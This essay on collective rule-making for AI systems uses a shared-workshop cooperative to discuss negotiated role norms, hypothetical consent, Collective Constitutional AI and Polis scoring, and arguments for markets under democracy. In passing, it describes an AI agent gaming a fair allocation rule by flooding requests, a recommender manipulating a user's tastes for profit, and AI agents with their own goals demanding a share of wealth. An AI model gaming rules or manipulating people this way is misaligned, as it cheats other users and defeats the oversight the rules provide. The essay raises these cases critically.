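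Taxes combine procedural and outcome-based judgments. The cooperative can collect the levy on hours without inspecting anyone's trades, but to choose the rate it must decide how unequal holdings may become. To set the charge for noise, it must estimate the harm, but it doesn't need to decide how many hours Ana should have compared with Ben.

A veto fits best with a procedural criterion, and it can give people power that doesn't depend on their usefulness. If any member can block a change to the cooperative's rules, the others still need Chloe's agreement even when nobody wants her hours or her varnishing. But giving 98 neighbours a veto over every swap would stop nearly all swaps, including the good ones. Chloe might also sell her veto cheaply if she needed money, unless the cooperative forbade the sale.

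All four protections also need someone to enforce them. The members who benefit from a floor may have the least power to defend it. If the cooperative wants a floor, it would be safer to adopt it while the others still need Chloe.

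## Agreeing on rules instead of approving each trade

The cooperative has to agree on a rule if it wants to adopt a floor while the others still need Chloe. Rules can also save its members a lot of work. If 100 members each receive 30 offers a week, they have to answer 3,000 offers. If they instead agreed that the system may move anyone's booking by up to an hour, as long as nobody planes timber while someone else is varnishing, most offers would need no answer. Each member would give up some chances to refuse individual changes in return for a say in the rule.

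### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named these two kinds of power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People use exit when they refuse an offer or leave an organization, and they use voice when they complain, argue or vote to change it. The accept-or-refuse test mainly protects exit. Ben can refuse a swap without explaining himself or getting anyone's agreement. Voice takes more effort and often fails, since Ben has only one vote in a hundred. But Chloe needs a rule or another workshop to keep dust off her varnish, because refusing swaps doesn't stop the others from planing timber next to her.

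Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained most effectively. Suppose a vote on quiet hours would pass 52 to 48. If ten members who want quiet have already moved to another workshop, it fails 42 to 48. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since the others have more reason to listen to Chloe if she might leave and stop paying her fees.

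### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, proposes that everyone with a stake in an AI system should help negotiate the standards for each role it plays. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would follow the norms society had settled on for a good assistant. The proposal belongs to the contractualist tradition in philosophy, which justifies rules by what people could agree to.

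Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When a company asks a rater which of two answers is less harmful, the rater judges both against a standard of harm and may personally enjoy the more harmful one. The rating is evidence about the standard, so it may be a mistake to count ratings as votes for what people want. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. A developer who cares only about their enjoyment would allow it, but one who asks what the chatbot ought to do might give copyright holders a veto. For judgments about harm, a developer might give more weight to the people most at risk, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

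Under this approach, people with different preferences need to agree on less. Ana, Ben and Chloe can't agree on how to rank timetables X, Y and Z, but they might easily agree that the system must keep their customer lists private and must not schedule dusty work next to varnishing. Different systems can also follow different norms, so people who disagree can each run their own system where it hardly affects outsiders.

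It seems easier to agree on norms than on a complete ranking of outcomes, but this is partly because norms, like a partial ordering, leave more undecided. For example, they wouldn't settle who gets Friday evening in a shared workshop.

Norms do better with changing preferences. A rule that the system must ask before moving someone's regular slot works just as well after Ben loses his day job as it did before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest norms about preference change itself. Under these norms, a good assistant wouldn't assume that a person wants the same things in different settings. When a choice is hard, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would let their values change through reflection and experiment, but wouldn't manipulate them.

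The video site earned the most by giving Ana a taste for accident clips. A norm against changing people's tastes for profit would forbid this, and the site's designers wouldn't have to decide whether her old taste or her new one counts. Someone still has to define manipulation, though, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Under their proposal, the people affected would draw the line in advance and could argue about it openly. This doesn't make the line easier to draw, but it seems better than leaving the decision to a designer choosing between eight objectives.

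There is also a political argument for norms. Companies and governments that could build a system to serve all of humanity impartially have little incentive to do so, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Negotiated norms require less benevolence because each developer can keep serving its own customers, within limits that leave everyone better off. But a developer that could profit by breaking those limits needs a reason to keep to them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on institutions to deter violations.

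### Consent that nobody gave

Because negotiation is slow, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also let AI systems follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Systems sometimes have to do this. Suppose the members have banned planing during varnishing, and Chloe starts gluing thin veneers, which dust also ruins. The rule doesn't cover gluing. If the system waited for the next meeting, Chloe would lose a lot of veneer, so it makes sense for the system to work out what the members would have said.

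But hypothetical consent doesn't bind people as actual consent does. Ronald Dworkin, who proposed the envy test, objected to Rawls's veil of ignorance on the grounds that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. Even if Ana would have sold her bench for $50 yesterday, Ben can't take it today and leave $50 on the floor. If people would agree to a rule, that can be evidence that the rule is fair, but relying on hypothetical consent gives a lot of power to whoever predicts what they would agree to. With AI, that may be the company that benefits from the prediction.

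The members could deal with this by making the system's guesses temporary. The system would extend the dust rule to glue, tell everyone the same day, and drop the extension at the next meeting unless the members voted to keep it. If it made 200 such guesses a year and 5% were wrong, there would be ten bad rules a year. With four meetings a year, none would last more than about three months unless the members voted to keep it by mistake.

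AI could also change the workshop faster than its members can renegotiate the rules. An agent that trades once a minute could make about 130,000 trades between two quarterly meetings. Many existing norms depend on human limits. A town council can promise to answer every letter because letters take time to write, but that promise would become unworkable if a single AI agent sent it 10,000 letters in an afternoon, even though nobody had broken a rule.

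One answer is to introduce AI gradually into roles that already have laws and norms, such as driving or bookkeeping, so that people only need to adapt the old rules. This is sensible if the change is gradual, but competition gives companies a reason to move faster. The cooperative could prepare for faster change by making new kinds of trade quicker to stop than to permit. For example, any five members could suspend a new kind of trade at once, while only a full meeting could approve it permanently. But five members could then also hold up a useful change for three months.

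### Rules written by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to test whether members of the public could write the rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform, to propose statements about how AI should behave and to vote on each other's statements. The organizers kept the statements with broad support, merged overlapping ones and rewrote them as the list of principles that constitutional AI requires. For instance, a statement that AI should give balanced information became an instruction to choose the more balanced of two answers.

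Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and it can score a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Support was not measured by simple majority. Suppose the cooperative has 70 furniture makers and 30 varnishers voting on two rules.

| Rule | Makers in favour | Varnishers in favour | All members in favour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members may run machines at any time | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.09 |
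| No machines for two hours each afternoon | 60% | 80% | 66% | 0.48 |

Each rule is supported by 66 of the 100 members, but the second scores more than five times as high because both groups mostly accept it. This scoring method protects a minority that votes together. It does much less for a minority scattered across both groups, such as members who use wheelchairs. It also tends to leave out the most divisive questions, since no answer to them scores well.

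Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including age, disability and race. These were 2023 models, but the result is still evidence that public input need not make a model worse.

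Test scores don't show whether the rules were legitimate, because a company could get the same scores with rules it had written alone. Legitimacy depends more on who took part and how much power they had. The exercise was closer to consultation than to self-government. The participants had a real say, but Anthropic helped design it and decided what to do with the resulting model. Almost everyone who uses chatbots, including everybody outside the United States, had no vote.

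Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the experiment as a step towards their own proposal. Ordinary people can debate a principle much more easily than the details of how a company trains a model. But the method is designed for language assistants, and they think the field still needs a general theory of how AI systems should make and follow agreements.

In 2025, OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared the answers with its Model Spec (the document that sets out their intended behaviour) and changed some of the rules. Again, the company decided which changes to make. Other researchers have tried to improve the discussion itself with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps people bring out, debate and revise competing views. LaCroix describes it as an attempt to approximate democratic deliberation. He notes that developers could preserve disagreement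 in this way but usually have commercial reasons to prefer a product that gives one consistent response.

### Markets and democracy in the far future

Societies already have ways to make rules for people who disagree. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets governed by democracy would remain the best institutions even in a future with vastly more capable AI and settlements in space. They examine whether the assumptions behind the standard arguments for each institution would still hold.

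| Argument | Their verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Markets reveal what people know and want | Holds | AI can combine information, but some of it exists only once people choose at real prices |
| Markets allocate goods efficiently | Holds, and may get stronger | AI makes it cheaper to bargain, check quality and enforce contracts |
| Markets reward innovation | Holds unless new ideas run out | Firms that innovate still gain customers |
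| Voters pool their information | Weakens | Individual predictions may become very accurate without voting |
| Democratic leaders provide public goods | Holds | Leaders still need the support of a large group |
| Democracy makes promises to share wealth believable | Uncertain | It depends partly on whether leaders still fear a revolt |
| Voters can remove bad leaders and policies | Gets stronger | The future is more uncertain, and a bad ruler could last much longer |
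| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | Gets stronger | There may be more kinds of disagreement, and conflict may do more damage |

The argument about pooling information goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if AI advice makes each voter right 99% of the time, voting can improve on that by at most one percentage point. The argument about removing bad leaders only requires that voters can tell when things are going badly, not that they know the best policy in advance.

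The argument about public goods depends on how many supporters a leader needs. Suppose the ruler of 1,000 people has $1 million to spend. A dictator who needs only ten supporters can give each $100,000. An elected leader who needs 501 could give each just under $2,000. If a $1 million water system is worth $5,000 to every resident, she will do better by building it. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why AI would change this, and the logic seems sound wherever leaders have to win honest elections.

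The argument about believable promises is more fragile. When rich people fear a revolt, they may promise to pay higher taxes, but everyone expects them to break that promise once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise hard to take back. If AI soldiers and police made revolt impossible, the rich would have less reason to make such a promise. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give ordinary citizens access to more powerful weapons, and that AI agents with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. But such weapons could be extremely dangerous for everybody, and giving AI agents a share might protect them without protecting people.

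Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argued that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens. The usual evidence comes from countries that live off oil exports, but Goldstein and Salib point out that such a government typically owns the oil and needs few citizens to help sell it. If citizens owned the AI systems, they could refuse to pay taxes or stop production. Even if one company owned everything, a majority could vote to tax it and share the money, and people with money would still influence what the economy produced. This is a good reply so long as votes continue to decide who governs and rich companies don't gain too much influence over the law.

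The case for markets also depends on democracy more than the table suggests. Goldstein and Salib aren't very worried about who first claims the resources of space, because trade would move those resources to the people who could use them best. But as with the right to a quiet evening, whoever held a resource first can still end up richer after trade puts it to its best use. To change that, people would have to vote for a tax or a different initial allocation, and Goldstein and Salib support redistribution by democratic governments.

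*Liberalism Forever* defends a procedure but judges it by its expected results. In one of its examples, a small group with good morals could seize power to steer society. The attempt has a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible value, for an expected 10%, while liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45%, so the paper concludes that the institutions are better. But if the group's chance of success were above 90%, the same calculation would favour the coup. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could object to the coup at any odds, because the people it would govern hadn't agreed to it. In Rawls's terms, *Liberalism Forever* treats markets and democracy more like a criminal trial, which is judged by whether it reaches the right verdict, than like a fair bet, whose result is fair whoever wins. In practice, no one could know the odds of a successful coup well enough to rely on them, which is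 another good reason to prefer liberal institutions.

Goldstein and Salib are firmer about hypothetical consent. Some philosophers have suggested that humanity should spend a long time reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible, and a superintelligent AI might be able to finish this reflection in an hour. If its conclusions surprised everyone, society could be made to obey them, or the AI could argue for them in public like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib call the second option the liberal one, and admit that the AI might not persuade many people. That would be a real loss if the AI is right. But under the first option, people would have to accept rules because a machine predicted that wiser versions of themselves would agree.

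### Who gets a vote

All of these procedures need someone to decide who takes part before anybody can agree on anything.

| Test | Negotiated role norms | Collective Constitutional AI | Markets under democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included? | Everyone with a stake, once somebody has decided who that is | About 1,000 American adults | Citizens, and perhaps some AI agents |
| Is consent actual or hypothetical? | Actual where possible and hypothetical elsewhere | Actual votes by participants, and none by other users | Actual votes, but the losing side is bound too |
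| How can a minority object? | By showing that it could reasonably reject a rule, or sometimes by using a veto | By withholding its support as a group | Through individual rights and limits on what a majority can do |
| How do the rules change? | By further negotiation | By another consultation, if the company holds one | Through elections, new laws and constitutional amendments |

Negotiated norms include the most people in principle, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open much of how the negotiation would work. They acknowledge that it would need new democratic bodies with authority over AI systems, and that people must form a group before anyone can find out what the group endorses. Existing democratic bodies usually represent people in one country, but an AI system may affect people in a hundred countries.

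AI agents make it harder to decide who votes. If each agent had a vote, Ana could register 99 copies of hers in a 100-member cooperative and outvote the other members 100 to 99. Goldstein and Salib would exclude agents that only do what their owners want, since those owners already have a vote. For AI systems with goals of their own, they consider capping the share of votes such systems can cast or limiting how fast they can reproduce.

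They would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them. The cooperative could protect its floor of 10 hours in the same way. If changing the floor takes a two-thirds vote, any 34 of the 100 members can block a cut, but they can also block an increase or stop the others from correcting a mistake. Making rules hard to change conflicts with the argument that democracy works well because no policy is final. One compromise is to make protections hard to remove but require a review every few years, so that members at least have to look at the evidence.

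LaCroix asks whose interests count in practice when they conflict. He distinguishes a system's shareholders, who build it, sell it, regulate it or use it, from its stakeholders, whom it affects. He argues that the worst problems tend to arise when these are different people. Shareholders choose the objectives and can see how the system works, while the other people affected often can't inspect it or challenge its decisions. His first group seems too broad, because someone who clicks "accept" on a chatbot's terms has hardly more control over it than a bystander. But the question is useful for the workshop, where the members might all vote for late-night machine hours that keep awake neighbours who had no vote.

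LaCroix also doubts that a fair procedure is enough, even if everyone affected takes part. Suppose the members and their neighbours all agree that scarce hours should go to whoever needs them most. The system can't observe need, so it counts requests, and Ana's agent learns to send 50 a day. Ana gets the hours even though the vote was fair and the rule was reasonable. The others may not find out why unless someone can examine the system's records. A vote on the rule is worth much more if the members also have the right to see how the system applies it.

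LaCroix would assign these problems to different institutions. Regulators and liability laws can limit what a system may aim at, audits and incident reports can show what it does, and public consultation or elected representatives can change whose interests it serves. He expects this work to continue as long as people use the system, because the system and their values will keep changing. In the workshop, members could set conditions for reopening a rule early, such as a complaint from a tenth of the people affected or an audit showing that one group had lost a quarter of its hours. The neighbours should be able to make such a complaint even though they have no hours to trade.

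Chloe may still lose every vote about noise. If there is another workshop nearby at a similar price, she can leave, so the members can reasonably settle many of their rules by majority vote. She can't leave if the government uses an AI system to decide whether she gets housing support, so she needs stronger rights inside that system, including a person who can hear her objection and has the authority to change the decision.
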